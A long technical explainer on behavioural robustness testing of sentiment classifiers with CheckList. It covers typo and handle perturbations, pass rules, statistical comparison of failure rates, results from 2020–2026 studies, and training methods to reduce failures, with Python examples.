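If every pair of adjacent characters is equally likely to be swapped, about a third of the swaps move a space. A swap like "grea tcrew" damages two words, so it may be more harmful than one inside a word. People make this mistake when typing, so there is no need to exclude it, but including it makes the typo test slightly different.

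Swaps of identical letters, which leave the text unchanged, have a smaller effect. If 3% of swaps did this, a true failure rate of 10% would appear as 9.7%. Testers can avoid the error by comparing each variant with its original and drawing another swap when the two are equal.

Only five of the 31 swaps change the sentiment word, "Great", including the one that swaps its last letter with the space after it. The share would be lower in a longer tweet with one sentiment word. Random swaps imitate careless typing fairly well, but a low failure rate may mostly reflect typos in neutral words such as "Denver". Editing sentiment words on purpose would better test whether the model recognises them when they are misspelt.

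### Texts to which a rule does not apply

CheckList can leave a text out of the count at two points, the first of which is before the model runs. In one repository example, a perturbation replaces "John" with "Luke" and "Mark", and returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value", when a sentence doesn't contain "John". Given two sentences about John and one about Mary, the program keeps the two about John and drops the one about Mary.

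The second point comes after the model has run, when the function that decides whether a case passes can return `None` to exclude that case from the count. If the airline cares most about catching complaints, a tester could use this to examine only the tweets that the model first labelled negative.

The denominator shrinks in both situations. If a perturbation returned the original text instead of `None`, every text without a contraction would count as a pass. Suppose 100 of 500 tweets contain a contraction and the model fails on ten of them. The failure rate is 10/100, or 10%, but including the other 400 tweets would lower it to 2%.

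### The pass rule

A failure in CheckList's sentiment tests requires both a flip and a change in probability beyond the tolerance of 0.1. Let *p* be the probability of the original label before the edit and *p*′ the probability of the same label after it. A variant fails if

label(*T*(*x*)) ≠ label(*x*) and |*p* − *p*′| > 0.1

Three cases show how the two conditions work together:

| *p* before | *p*′ after | Change | Does the label flip? | Result |
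|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | yes | pass |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | yes | fail |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | no | pass |

Because of the tolerance, CheckList does not count a label flip close to the cut-off as a failure. A CheckList failure rate can therefore understate how often labels flip, but never overstate it.

The third case is more debatable. The probability fell by more than in the other two, but the variant passes because the label stayed the same. That suits an airline that only sorts tweets into three groups. If the airline instead averaged the probabilities to track its customers' mood from day to day, a drop of 0.35 caused by one typo would be a problem, and it would be better to fail any change greater than 0.1, whether or not the label flips.

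The published rule refers to "the probability" without specifying which label it belongs to. With two labels this hardly matters, because if one probability falls by 0.2, the other rises by 0.2. With three labels it can decide the result:

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | positive |
| Variant | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.38 | negative |

The variant passes because the probability of the original label, positive, changes by only 0.07. It would fail if the test tracked the new label, negative, whose probability changes by 0.17. Comparing the winning probability before and after (0.45 and 0.42) would be the worst choice, because a model that went from 95% positive to 95% negative would show no change and pass. Tracking the original label catches that case but misses some flips, like this one, in which probability moves mainly between the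 other two labels.

### The neutral band

The commercial services had a neutral label, and counting probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral let Ribeiro and colleagues put BERT and RoBERTa through the same tests. A two-label model normally has one cut-off, at 0.5. The neutral band removes that cut-off and creates two new ones, so it changes which edits cause a failure:

| Positive probability | With one cut-off at 0.5 | With the neutral band |
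|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.58 | positive both times: pass | positive to neutral, change of 0.12: fail |
| 0.56 → 0.44 | positive to negative, change of 0.12: fail | neutral both times: pass |
| 0.70 → 0.62 | positive both times: pass | positive to neutral, change of 0.08: pass |
| 0.70 → 0.30 | positive to negative, change of 0.40: fail | positive to negative, change of 0.40: fail |

A flip between positive and negative now has to cross the whole neutral band, a distance of at least 1/3, so it always exceeds the tolerance of 0.1 and fails. Only flips into or out of the neutral band can pass.

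The band makes the labels comparable in form, but a probability near 0.5 can mean that the text is mixed or that the model is uncertain, as well as that the text is neutral. BERT failed 94.6% of a set of plainly neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", because it placed them outside the band. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed the poor results on neutral texts to training with only two labels. In an invariance test, a flip from positive to neutral in one of these models is therefore better understood as a loss of confidence than as a prediction that the writer has no opinion.

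The sentiment suite reads predictions from a file with four numbers per line: the label, followed by the probabilities of negative, neutral and positive. A two-label model supplies no probability for neutral, so the tester has to construct one. The table above uses the change in the positive probability throughout, which avoids this problem. Another conversion could change the result for flips close to the tolerance, so two teams comparing failure rates should use the same conversion.

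### Several variants in one test case

A perturbation can return one variant or a list of them. The label must stay the same for every variant, so a case fails if any variant changes it. CheckList's summary gives the number of cases and the share that failed.

Suppose each variant fails with probability *q*, independently of the others. With *k* variants per text,

failure rate = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

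If each variant fails 3% of the time, four variants give 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%. The failure rate continues to rise with the number of variants, even though the model and the kind of edit stay the same:

| Variants per text | Failure rate if each variant fails 3% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 26.3% |
| 20 | 45.6% |

In practice, a tweet's variants don't fail independently. A tweet near a cut-off may fail with almost any edit, while a strongly worded one passes with all of them. If the same 3% of tweets failed with all four variants, the failure rate would be 3%. If no tweet failed with more than one variant, it would be 12%, the maximum. The figure of 11.5% is close to that maximum, and the true rate for four variants would probably be lower.

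Even so, the effect can reverse a comparison between two kinds of edit. In the 2020 results, Amazon's service failed 24.8% of the cases with added links and handles and 10.4% of those with one typo. If the first test had used ten independent variants per tweet and the second had used one, a failure rate of 2.8% per variant would have produced the 24.8%. A single added link or handle would then have caused fewer failures than a single typo.

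Two tests are easier to compare if each uses one randomly chosen variant per text. A tester who wants to keep all the variants can report both the share of cases that failed and the share of variants that failed.

### Running a test

A typo test takes only a few lines of code. In this example, `model` is any classifier with a function that returns a probability for each label:

```python
from checklist.perturb import Perturb
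from checklist.test_types import INV
from checklist.pred_wrapper import PredictorWrapper

tweets = ["Great crew on the Denver flight.",
          "You've lost my bag again.",
          "Thanks for the quick rebooking."]

cases = Perturb.perturb(tweets, Perturb.add_typos)
test = INV(**cases)
test.run(PredictorWrapper.wrap_softmax(model.predict_proba))
test.summary()
```

`Perturb.perturb` creates the variants, `INV` specifies that the predictions should stay the same, and `wrap_softmax` converts the model's probabilities into the form CheckList needs. The summary lists the number of cases, the failure rate and some example failures.

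To make the pass rule explicit, the tester can write it as a function and give it to the test:

```python
from checklist.expect import Expect

def same_label(orig_pred, pred, orig_conf, conf,
               labels=None, meta=None):
    change = abs(orig_conf[orig_pred] - conf[orig_pred])
    return pred == orig_pred or change <= 0.1

test = INV(**cases, expect=Expect.pairwise(same_label))
```

Here `orig_pred` and `pred` are the labels before and after the edit, and `orig_conf` and `conf` are the probabilities. The function returns `True` for a pass. The repository's example of a pairwise function, `changed_pred`, returns `True` when the labels differ, so copying it into an invariance test would count every flip as a pass.

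Because the edits are random, a second run of this code will usually produce different typos. To compare models, the tester should save one set of variants and use it for all of them. The released sentiment suite does this with fixed texts, and it includes the stored predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and the three commercial services, so anyone can recompute the 2020 scores without access to the services as they were then.

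### The state of the software

CheckList is a small package whose modules include one for perturbations, one for expectations and one for test types (Ribeiro, 2020, *Welcome to checklist's documentation!*). Ribeiro and colleagues released the first version on 5 May 2020 and version 0.0.11, the latest in the package's release list, on 24 May 2021.

Development has largely stopped since then. As of spring 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, had recorded 201 commits (saved changes to the code) by 13 people, with the last update to the repository on 9 January 2024. The project had 11 open issues and about 2,030 stars, GitHub's bookmarks. It wasn't archived, and its MIT licence lets anyone copy and change the code. Its visual tools require the classic Jupyter Notebook and don't work in the newer JupyterLab. However, the perturbations and the pass rule are simple enough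 that a tester could rewrite them in an afternoon, and the new version could also exclude unchanged variants and use a fixed number of variants per text.

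## 2020 to 2026: what the tests found in dedicated sentiment classifiers

A dedicated sentiment classifier is a model trained for this one task, unlike a chatbot that receives the task as an instruction. Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList results for five such classifiers in 2020. They queried the Microsoft, Google and Amazon services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The services may have changed in the more than six years since then, so these figures are not a guide to choosing a supplier. Later studies by other teams used research models instead.

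### Results for five classifiers

These are the failure rates for the invariance tests in the paper:

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random link or handle added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| One typo | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Neutral word replaced | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Place name replaced | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
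| Personal name replaced | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |

For every classifier, the typo test had the lowest or second-lowest failure rate of the five tests. Adding links and handles caused more failures, and Amazon's service failed on almost a quarter of the tweets in that test. The number of variants per tweet may explain part of the difference between this test and the typo test.

The failure rates in the table are probably higher than those across the whole suite, because Ribeiro and colleagues picked tests with high failure rates for publication. The table omits the tests for punctuation, contractions and two typos.

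Typos caused failures more often in duplicate-question detection, where BERT and RoBERTa models tuned for the task failed 18.2% and 12.0% of the typo cases. A typo in almost any word of a question can hide what it is about, whereas most random typos in a tweet miss the sentiment words.

RoBERTa had the lowest or joint lowest failure rate on four of the five tests, even though it had learned sentiment from film reviews, not tweets. Ribeiro and colleagues were surprised at how well the two research models did. Part of RoBERTa's advantage may come from rarely predicting "neutral". It labelled 81.8% of a set of plainly neutral sentences as positive or negative, so it seems to have given few probabilities in the middle of the scale. Fewer texts would then fall near a cut-off, where a small edit can change the label.

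### Why the negation rates are so much higher

Negation caused far more failures than any surface edit:

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

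BERT and RoBERTa differed by 1.4 points on typos but by 77.6 points on sentences with the negation at the end.

The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, though. The negation tests are minimum functionality tests, which count every wrong answer as a failure, whereas invariance tests miss errors that stay the same when the text changes. Sentences from one template are also so similar that a classifier tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Amazon's 100% failure rate shows that its service could not handle one construction, but it was right most of the time on sentences like "The food is not poor".

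How much each weakness matters also depends on how often it comes up. Suppose 20% of an airline's tweets contain a typo and 5% of those get a wrong label because of it, which makes ten errors per 1,000 tweets. If 1% of the tweets end in something like "but it wasn't" and the classifier gets 85% of them wrong, that makes 8.5 errors per 1,000. With these invented frequencies, typos cause slightly more errors, even though the classifier fails on them much less often.

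### A session with Microsoft's own team

Of the three commercial services, Microsoft's had the lowest failure rates for links and typos. Its team already tested it more thoroughly than researchers usually test their models, using public benchmarks and the team's own collections of difficult texts, such as those with negations or emojis. The team also added new examples whenever it fixed a bug. Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team to a session of about five hours to find out whether CheckList could add anything to this testing. They explained the method but did not show the team the tests they had already written.

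The team came up with about 30 tests. Half were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split about evenly between invariance and directional tests. The team had time to program about 20. Some dealt with sentiment that no single word expresses. For instance, "I wish it was good" implies that it wasn't, and "There was no AC" is a complaint only if the writer expected air conditioning.

The team found many bugs it had not known about, planned to fix them in the next version and asked for the software. The paper does not count these bugs or match them to test types, so it is unclear whether any involved typos or links. Ribeiro also worked at Microsoft Research, so the praise came from colleagues at the same company. The session suggests that a list of capabilities helps even experienced testers, but it provides no specific evidence about surface edits.

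### How much chance could have changed the figures

The usual 95% margin for a failure rate is 1.96 times its standard error. If testers drew many random samples and added this margin on both sides of each result, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. For Amazon's 24.8% on links and handles, with 500 tweets, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.248 × 0.752 / 500) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points, so the interval runs from 21.0% to 28.6%. The same calculation gives these intervals for all five classifiers:

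| Classifier | Links and handles | One typo |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.0–12.2% | 3.6–7.6% |
| Google | 10.4–16.4% | 7.5–12.9% |
| Amazon | 21.0–28.6% | 7.7–13.1% |
| BERT | 8.6–14.2% | 3.3–7.1% |
| RoBERTa | 5.1–9.7% | 2.1–5.5% |

Amazon's interval for links lies well above the other four, so sampling error can't explain its poor result. The order of Microsoft, BERT and RoBERTa on typos is much less certain.

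The margin of error covers only the chance variation from sampling similar tweets. It doesn't indicate how the classifiers would do on hotel reviews or with typos that people really make. It also doesn't account for selection. When researchers publish the highest rates from a large set of tests, some of those rates are high partly by chance, and repeating the tests with new tweets would tend to give slightly lower ones.

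### Comparing two classifiers on the same tweets

Checking whether two classifiers' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them here, because both received the same tweets. Only the tweets on which exactly one classifier fails help show which is better.

McNemar's test uses just those tweets. Let *b* be the number on which only the first classifier fails and *c* the number on which only the second does. If the two are equally robust, each of these tweets is like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* should be about the same. The test calculates

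χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the classifiers were equally robust.

Take Microsoft's 5.6% and RoBERTa's 3.8% on typos, which correspond to 28 and 19 failures in 500 tweets. The difference is nine tweets, but what that difference is worth depends on how many of the failures the two have in common:

| Tweets on which both fail | Only Microsoft fails (*b*) | Only RoBERTa fails (*c*) | χ² | Above 3.84? |
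|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 19 | 1.72 | no |
| 10 | 18 | 9 | 3.00 | no |
| 15 | 13 | 4 | 4.76 | yes |

In the first row, a split of 28 to 19 could easily be chance. In the last, the classifiers disagree on only 17 tweets, and 13 of those go against Microsoft, which is harder to attribute to chance. The two failure rates are the same in every row, so nobody can tell from the published percentages alone whether RoBERTa was really better. Readers can count the shared failures using the predictions stored with CheckList's released suite. When *b* + *c* is small, as in the last row, an exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities is safer than χ². For that row it gives a probability of 4.9%, just below the usual 5% limit.

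### The same tests on BigBird

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) applied all five of CheckList's robustness tests to BigBird, a BERT-style model that accepts longer texts. The model was trained on SST three times, each with a different random seed, which is the starting number for random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples.

Their main interest was a training method called explanation regularization. People first mark the words that justify a sentence's label. During training, the model then incurs a penalty when it relies on other words. The table gives the results for ordinary training, with the standard deviation across the three seeds, and the range of averages for six versions of the method:

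| Edit | Ordinary training | With marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Links and handles | 9.8% (± 0.5) | 7.3–10.3% |
| Punctuation | 3.9% (± 0.9) | 1.9–3.8% |
| One typo | 2.6% (± 0.9) | 2.0–3.1% |
| Two typos | 3.9% (± 0.7) | 3.3–4.7% |
| Contractions | 1.0% (± 0.0) | 0.5–1.0% |

BigBird's results resemble those of BERT and RoBERTa, and links and handles again cause more failures than typos. Changes to punctuation and contractions, which the CheckList paper left out, are fairly harmless. A second typo raises the failure rate from 2.6% to 3.9%. If each typo caused failures independently, the rate for two would be 1 − 0.974², or 5.1%. The lower figure suggests that almost any typo changes the prediction for some tweets, while most tweets withstand two, although the spread between seeds makes this uncertain.

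Marking words did not reduce typo failures by more than the differences between seeds could explain. This is understandable, since marking "great" as important does not help a model recognise "graet". Punctuation failures fell in all six versions, though in one only from 3.9% to 3.8%.

It is less clear whether BigBird's 2.6% failure rate on typos is really better than BERT's 5.2%. Joshi and colleagues define a failure as an incorrect prediction, which can't apply literally to unlabeled tweets, and they don't mention a tolerance. Leaving out the tolerance could only raise the failure rate, but it could be lower if they also left out the neutral band.

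Negation was a problem for BigBird too. It failed 59.7% of the cases in a test where the edit should have turned a negative sentence positive. The standard deviation of the failure rate across random training seeds was 9.5 percentage points, about ten times as large as for typos.

### Ten training runs of one model

Two training runs can have the same failure rate and still fail on different texts. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SST-2 with ten random seeds. Nine of the models scored between 94.15% and 95.07% accuracy on the validation set. The tenth scored 90.83%, and the researchers left it out of most of their analysis.

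They measured how far the nine models agreed on their errors with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that people normally use to compare human raters:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed agreement between pairs of models and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

| Errors compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels on SST-2 validation sentences | 0.39 |
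| Flips after replacing neutral words | 0.09 |
| Flips after replacing names with names from positive reviews, in positive reviews | 0.01 |
| Flips after replacing "Hollywood" with another film industry | −0.07 |
| Flips after replacing personal names | −0.09 |

The models agreed moderately on which ordinary sentences they got wrong, but hardly at all on which edits flipped their predictions. When flips are rare, kappa over all inputs can't fall much further below zero than the share of inputs that flip. A kappa of −0.09 would then require each model to flip on at least 8% of the inputs, with no overlap between models. Khurana and colleagues more likely calculated kappa only over inputs on which at least one model failed. This makes agreement look lower, but the contrast between the first row and the rest would remain.

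They also tried stochastic weight averaging, which averages a model's internal values from several points in training. It reduced most failure rates slightly, but the models still failed on different inputs from one another. Agreement on neutral words, for example, rose only from 0.09 to 0.14.

None of these tests involved typos, punctuation or links. If surface edits behave the same way, which seems likely, an airline that retrains its classifier every month could see a steady failure rate while the list of failing tweets changes each time. A tweet that failed in May and passes in June would then be weak evidence that the developers had fixed anything. Comparing failure rates over several training runs would give them better evidence. Low agreement also means that two models share few failures, so McNemar's test is barely more sensitive than a comparison of separate samples.

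### Much larger losses on film reviews

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, reported far greater damage from typos. They tuned four models on SST and measured accuracy before and after editing the test sentences, with at most one edit per sentence:

| Model | No edit | Letters swapped | Neighbouring key | Common misspelling | Word repeated |
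|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.2% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 62.0% | 87.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.0% | 76.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% | 90.1% |
| XLNet | 93.1% | 73.8% | 75.9% | 65.6% | 88.5% |
| ELMo | 87.6% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 64.1% | 80.6% |

ELMo, which builds its word representations from characters, lost 9.5 points when letters were swapped, while the other three models lost between 13.9 and 19.3. This fits earlier evidence from translation that character-level input helps models handle accidental typos.

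A loss of accuracy is not a failure rate, but it sets a lower limit on one. With two labels, a flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one, so

loss of accuracy = share going from right to wrong − share going from wrong to right

flip rate = share going from right to wrong + share going from wrong to right

BERT's loss of 13.9 points therefore means at least 13.9% of its labels flipped, compared with a failure rate of 5.2% in CheckList's typo test. CheckList's tolerance leaves some flips uncounted, but probably too few to explain the difference.

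Changes in meaning can't explain the losses either. Moradi and Samwald showed 20 people texts with one to three edits of kinds the researchers expected to be harmless. The participants judged 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning.

Until somebody repeats the experiment, the paper's typo figures are weaker evidence than the lower rates from CheckList and *ER-TEST*, for two reasons. First, the paper describes the data as having five sentiment classes and 2,210 test sentences, but accuracies above 90% look like results for two classes, and the two-class test set has only 1,821 sentences. Second, further edits had oddly little effect. Averaged over all character edits, BERT lost 17.4 points with at most one edit per sentence, 18.9 with two, 20.1 with three and 21.3 with four. If one edit lowers the score by 17 points, three more should lower it by more than another four, unless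 nearly all the loss comes from a small group of fragile sentences. A second typo raised BigBird's failures by half, but it raised BERT's loss here by less than a tenth.

### Three flips in 200 texts

Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT from 2019, on about 200 short reviews. The study is recent, but the model is not. Assuming exactly 200 texts, their percentages correspond to these counts:

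| Edit | Reported result | Labels that flipped | 95% interval for the flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 100.0% unchanged | 0 | 0–1.9% |
| Typos | 98.5% unchanged | 3 | 0.5–4.3% |
| Word order | 96.5% unchanged | 7 | 1.7–7.0% |
| Negation | 28.5% flipped, as they should | 57 | 22.7–35.1% |

The simple margin formula fails for such small counts. For three flips in 200 it gives an interval from −0.2% to 3.2%, and a flip rate can't be negative. The table uses the Wilson interval instead, which contains all the true rates under which the observed count would not be surprising:

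(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of texts and *z* = 1.96

The model kept its label for every synonym tested, but its true flip rate could still be almost 2%.

Karanam and Bhargav's abstract says the model is vulnerable to "textual noise", and they later contrast its "noticeable decrease in consistency" under typos with its robustness to changes in word order. Their figures don't support either statement. Typos flipped three labels and word-order changes flipped seven, and the two intervals overlap too much to establish which edit does more harm. Typos changed the model's confidence by an average of only 0.0045. Their flip rate of 1.5% is low and close to BigBird's 2.6%, though it could still matter to a company that processes a million reviews a day, because 15,000 labels would change if every review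 contained a typo.

Two of the published typo failures may be improvements. In one review, the film's ambitions "far exceed the abilities" of, presumably, its makers, and the other describes a "disjointed, haphazard script". DistilBERT labelled both reviews positive, but switched to negative when a letter was missing from "exceed" in the first and "breathe" in the second. Most readers would call both reviews critical, so the typos seem to have led the model to the right answer. The invariance test correctly detected a problem, but the error was in the model's label for the correctly spelt text.

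The negation result looks much worse for the model, since fewer than a third of the labels flipped. However, the rule that inserted "not" sometimes produced sentences without a clear meaning, such as "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". Karanam and Bhargav list this sentence as a violation because its label changed from negative to positive, although they wanted the label to change, so it is unclear what the 28.5% counts. Khurana and colleagues left their tests with automatically added negations out of their conclusions because the expected labels did not always make sense. CheckList's template sentences are less natural than real reviews, but their meaning is clear, so BERT's 84.8% failure rate on negations at the end of a sentence is better evidence of a real weakness.

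## 2020 to 2026: making models pass

A team whose sentiment classifier fails too many invariance tests can clean the text before classification, train the classifier on edited texts, or penalise it during training when an edit changes its prediction. If the classifier is a language model that follows instructions, the team can also state the invariance requirement in the prompt. Each method can lower the failure rate, but sometimes it also reduces accuracy, and sometimes it works only for the kinds of edit the team anticipated.

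### Cleaning the text first

Suppose a cleaning step *c* runs before the classifier *f*. The invariance test then expects

*f*(*c*(*T*(*x*))) = *f*(*c*(*x*))

If *c* turns the original and its variant into the same string, the classifier receives the same input twice and can't fail. Here are three cleaning steps applied to a variant with a typo or an added handle:

| Cleaning step | Original after cleaning | Variant after cleaning | Can the label flip? |
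|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "Graet" to "Great" | Great crew on the Denver flight. | Great crew on the Denver flight. | no |
| Replace handles with "@user" | Great crew on the Denver flight. | Great crew on the Denver flight. @user | yes |
| Delete handles | Great crew on the Denver flight. | Great crew on the Denver flight. | no |

A spelling corrector that handles one word at a time has no basis for choosing between two words that are equally close to a typo. In "You've lsot my bag again.", swapping the first two letters of "lsot" gives "slot", and swapping the middle two gives "lost". Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser therefore used the surrounding words, but it also relied on each word's first letter, which CheckList's typos can move.

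A corrector can also damage correct text. Airline customers use names, airport codes and slang that a dictionary may not contain. An invariance test is unlikely to detect the damage, because the corrector alters the original and the variant in the same way. Comparing accuracy on labelled tweets with and without the corrector would detect it.

A common solution for handles and links is to replace them with fixed placeholders. The sentiment model released with TweetEval, a 2020 collection of tweet classification tasks, comes with code that splits a tweet at its spaces, then replaces every piece starting with "@" with "@user" and every piece starting with "http" with "http". This crude rule removes the comma in "@JetBlue," along with the name, and leaves "(@JetBlue" unchanged because it starts with a bracket.

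Placeholders remove the differences between random handles and between random links. If a test adds five random handles and five random links to each tweet, one at a time, placeholders reduce the ten variants to two different inputs. If each different input had an independent 3% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure per tweet would drop from 26.3% to 5.9%.

However, a tweet with a handle still differs from a tweet without one, and an invariance test measures that difference. The placeholder may even increase it. Suppose most training tweets with a handle are complaints, because people address an airline when something has gone wrong. Each of thousands of different handles would appear only a few times, but a single placeholder, "@user", appears in every one of those complaints, so the classifier can easily learn to treat it as a negative sign. Adding "@user" to the tweet about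 the Denver crew might then lower the predicted probability that the tweet is positive.

Deleting handles would solve this problem but remove needed information from other tweets. For example, "@united is better than @JetBlue" would become "is better than". A less damaging fix is to add "@user" to randomly chosen training texts, whatever their label, so that it no longer predicts the label.

### Training on edited copies

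Adding "@user" at random is a form of data augmentation, which means adding edited copies of the training texts and giving each copy the label of its original. TextAttack has a ready-made tool for this called `CheckListAugmenter`. Like the library's CheckList attack, it leaves out typos, so a tester who wants them has to combine the library's character edits:

```python
from textattack.augmentation import Augmenter
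from textattack.transformations import (
    CompositeTransformation, WordSwapQWERTY,
    WordSwapRandomCharacterDeletion)

typos = Augmenter(
    transformation=CompositeTransformation(
        [WordSwapQWERTY(), WordSwapRandomCharacterDeletion()]),
    pct_words_to_swap=0.1,
    transformations_per_example=2)

copies = typos.augment("Great crew on the Denver flight.")
```

This code makes up to two copies of the tweet and puts a typo in about a tenth of the words in each, either a neighbouring-key error or a dropped letter. The team then adds the copies to the training data with the label "positive".

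Copying a sentence's label to an edited version assumes that the edit preserves the meaning, but some edits in TextAttack's tutorial change it. In one source sentence, the writer would love to go to Japan "but the tickets are 500 dollars". The CheckList tool produces a harmless copy that only expands "I'd" to "I would", but another copy lowers the price to 75 dollars, which makes the complaint much weaker. A typo rule in the same tutorial turns "create" into "crate", a different word. The library's synonym tool produces worse copies, such as "I'd dear to operate to Japan but the ticket are 500 buck". A classifier trained on many such copies would learn from some wrong labels and many nonsensical sentences.

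The tutorial demonstrates these tools but does not measure whether their output improves a classifier. The evidence from before 2020 is mixed. Training on misspelt text barely protected Pruthi and colleagues' BERT against typos chosen to fool it. Such training helped Belinkov and Bisk's translation system with swapped letters but not with natural misspellings.

The number of possible typos helps explain this. The tweet about the Denver crew allows 20 letter swaps within words, so two copies with one swap each cover at most a tenth of them, and none of the typos that drop or add a letter. A random typo at test time will often resemble one from training, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Augmentation also takes time, because two copies of each of the 67,000 training sentences in SST-2 would triple the training set.

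### Penalising changed predictions

Augmentation requires labelled originals. A consistency penalty doesn't, because it compares the model's two predictions with each other. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, becomes

loss = task loss + *λ* · *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*T*(*x*)))

The task loss is the usual penalty for predicting wrong labels. *D* is a divergence, a number that grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more, and *λ* is its weight. A team can calculate the task loss on labelled reviews and the divergence on unlabelled tweets.

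A common choice for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero whenever the two predictions are equal. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, used cross-entropy instead. With *p*ₖ for the original's probability of label *k* and *q*ₖ for the variant's, it is

−Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

The two measures rank the same pairs differently:

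| Positive probability, original | Positive probability, variant | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy penalises the consistent but unsure prediction in the third row more than the inconsistent one in the first. If training can adjust both predictions, the loss is lowest when the model is certain of the same label both times, whether or not that label is correct.

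If the weight *λ* on the consistency penalty is too large, the loss can favour a classifier that ignores the text. Suppose a classifier gives a positive tweet a probability of 0.90 before a typo and 0.60 after it. The task loss is −log 0.90, or 0.11, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty is 0.23. A classifier that returned 0.50 for every text would have a task loss of 0.69 and no penalty. The first classifier's total loss is 0.33 with *λ* = 1, which is lower than 0.69, but 2.37 with *λ* = 10, which is higher. A classifier that recognised the misspelt word would have a lower loss than either, but training may reach the constant solution more easily.

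### Comparing groups of texts

A penalty on pairs needs a rule that produces the variants, which is easy to write for typos but hard for something like a writer's dialect. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked out what developers can do with ordinary texts alone. They call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a feature *Z*, such as whether the writer types carelessly, if its prediction would have been the same had only *Z* been different.

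Their penalty measures how far the classifier's predictions differ between training texts with the feature and those without it. The marginal version compares the whole groups. The conditional version compares only texts with the same correct label. The right version depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

Consider star ratings, where the customer's opinion comes first and the text expresses it. Suppose that angry customers type more carelessly:

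| Tweets | Negative | Not negative | Labelled negative by a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with typos | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| 1,000 without typos | 400 | 600 | 40% |

The perfect classifier ignores typos, but its predictions for the two groups still differ by 30 points because one group has 700 negative tweets and the other has 400. The marginal penalty would push it towards making mistakes. The conditional penalty compares predictions for the negative tweets in each group, which do not differ, so it does not change the classifier.

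The situation is different if readers create the label after reading the text. Veitch and colleagues use the example of predicting whether shoppers will vote a review "helpful", where the prediction should not depend on the review's sentiment. Imagine that books attract more positive reviews than shoes and that book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily. A review of shoes then has to be better written to earn the same votes. Among the helpful reviews, the negative ones will tend to be the better written, so a classifier that relied only on the quality of the writing would score them higher. The conditional penalty would punish this sensible classifier. The marginal penalty would not, provided that positive and negative reviews are equally well written overall. (If the link between sentiment and votes comes instead from the way somebody selected the reviews, the conditional version is the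 right one again.)

By this reasoning, star-rated reviews and SST-2 may need different penalties, because reviewers wrote their text to express an opinion they already held, whereas paid readers chose SST-2's labels based on finished sentences.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory with a change similar to a systematic typo. They took the first 20 tokens of Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and added one of two meaningless endings to the words "the" and "and", as in "thexxxxx". They arranged the data so that guessing from the ending alone whether a review was positive would be right 70% of the time. After fine-tuning BERT on about 13,000 of these reviews, they swapped the endings in the test reviews and counted how many predictions changed. The conditional penalty, which is the right one for star ratings, reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty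 reduced it to 2.8% at best, and only with a loss of accuracy.

Using the wrong penalty can be worse than using none. In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product belonged to the category "Clothing", which should not have depended on the review's sentiment. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. Too strong a penalty also does harm. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, some heavily penalised models gave the same answer to every input.

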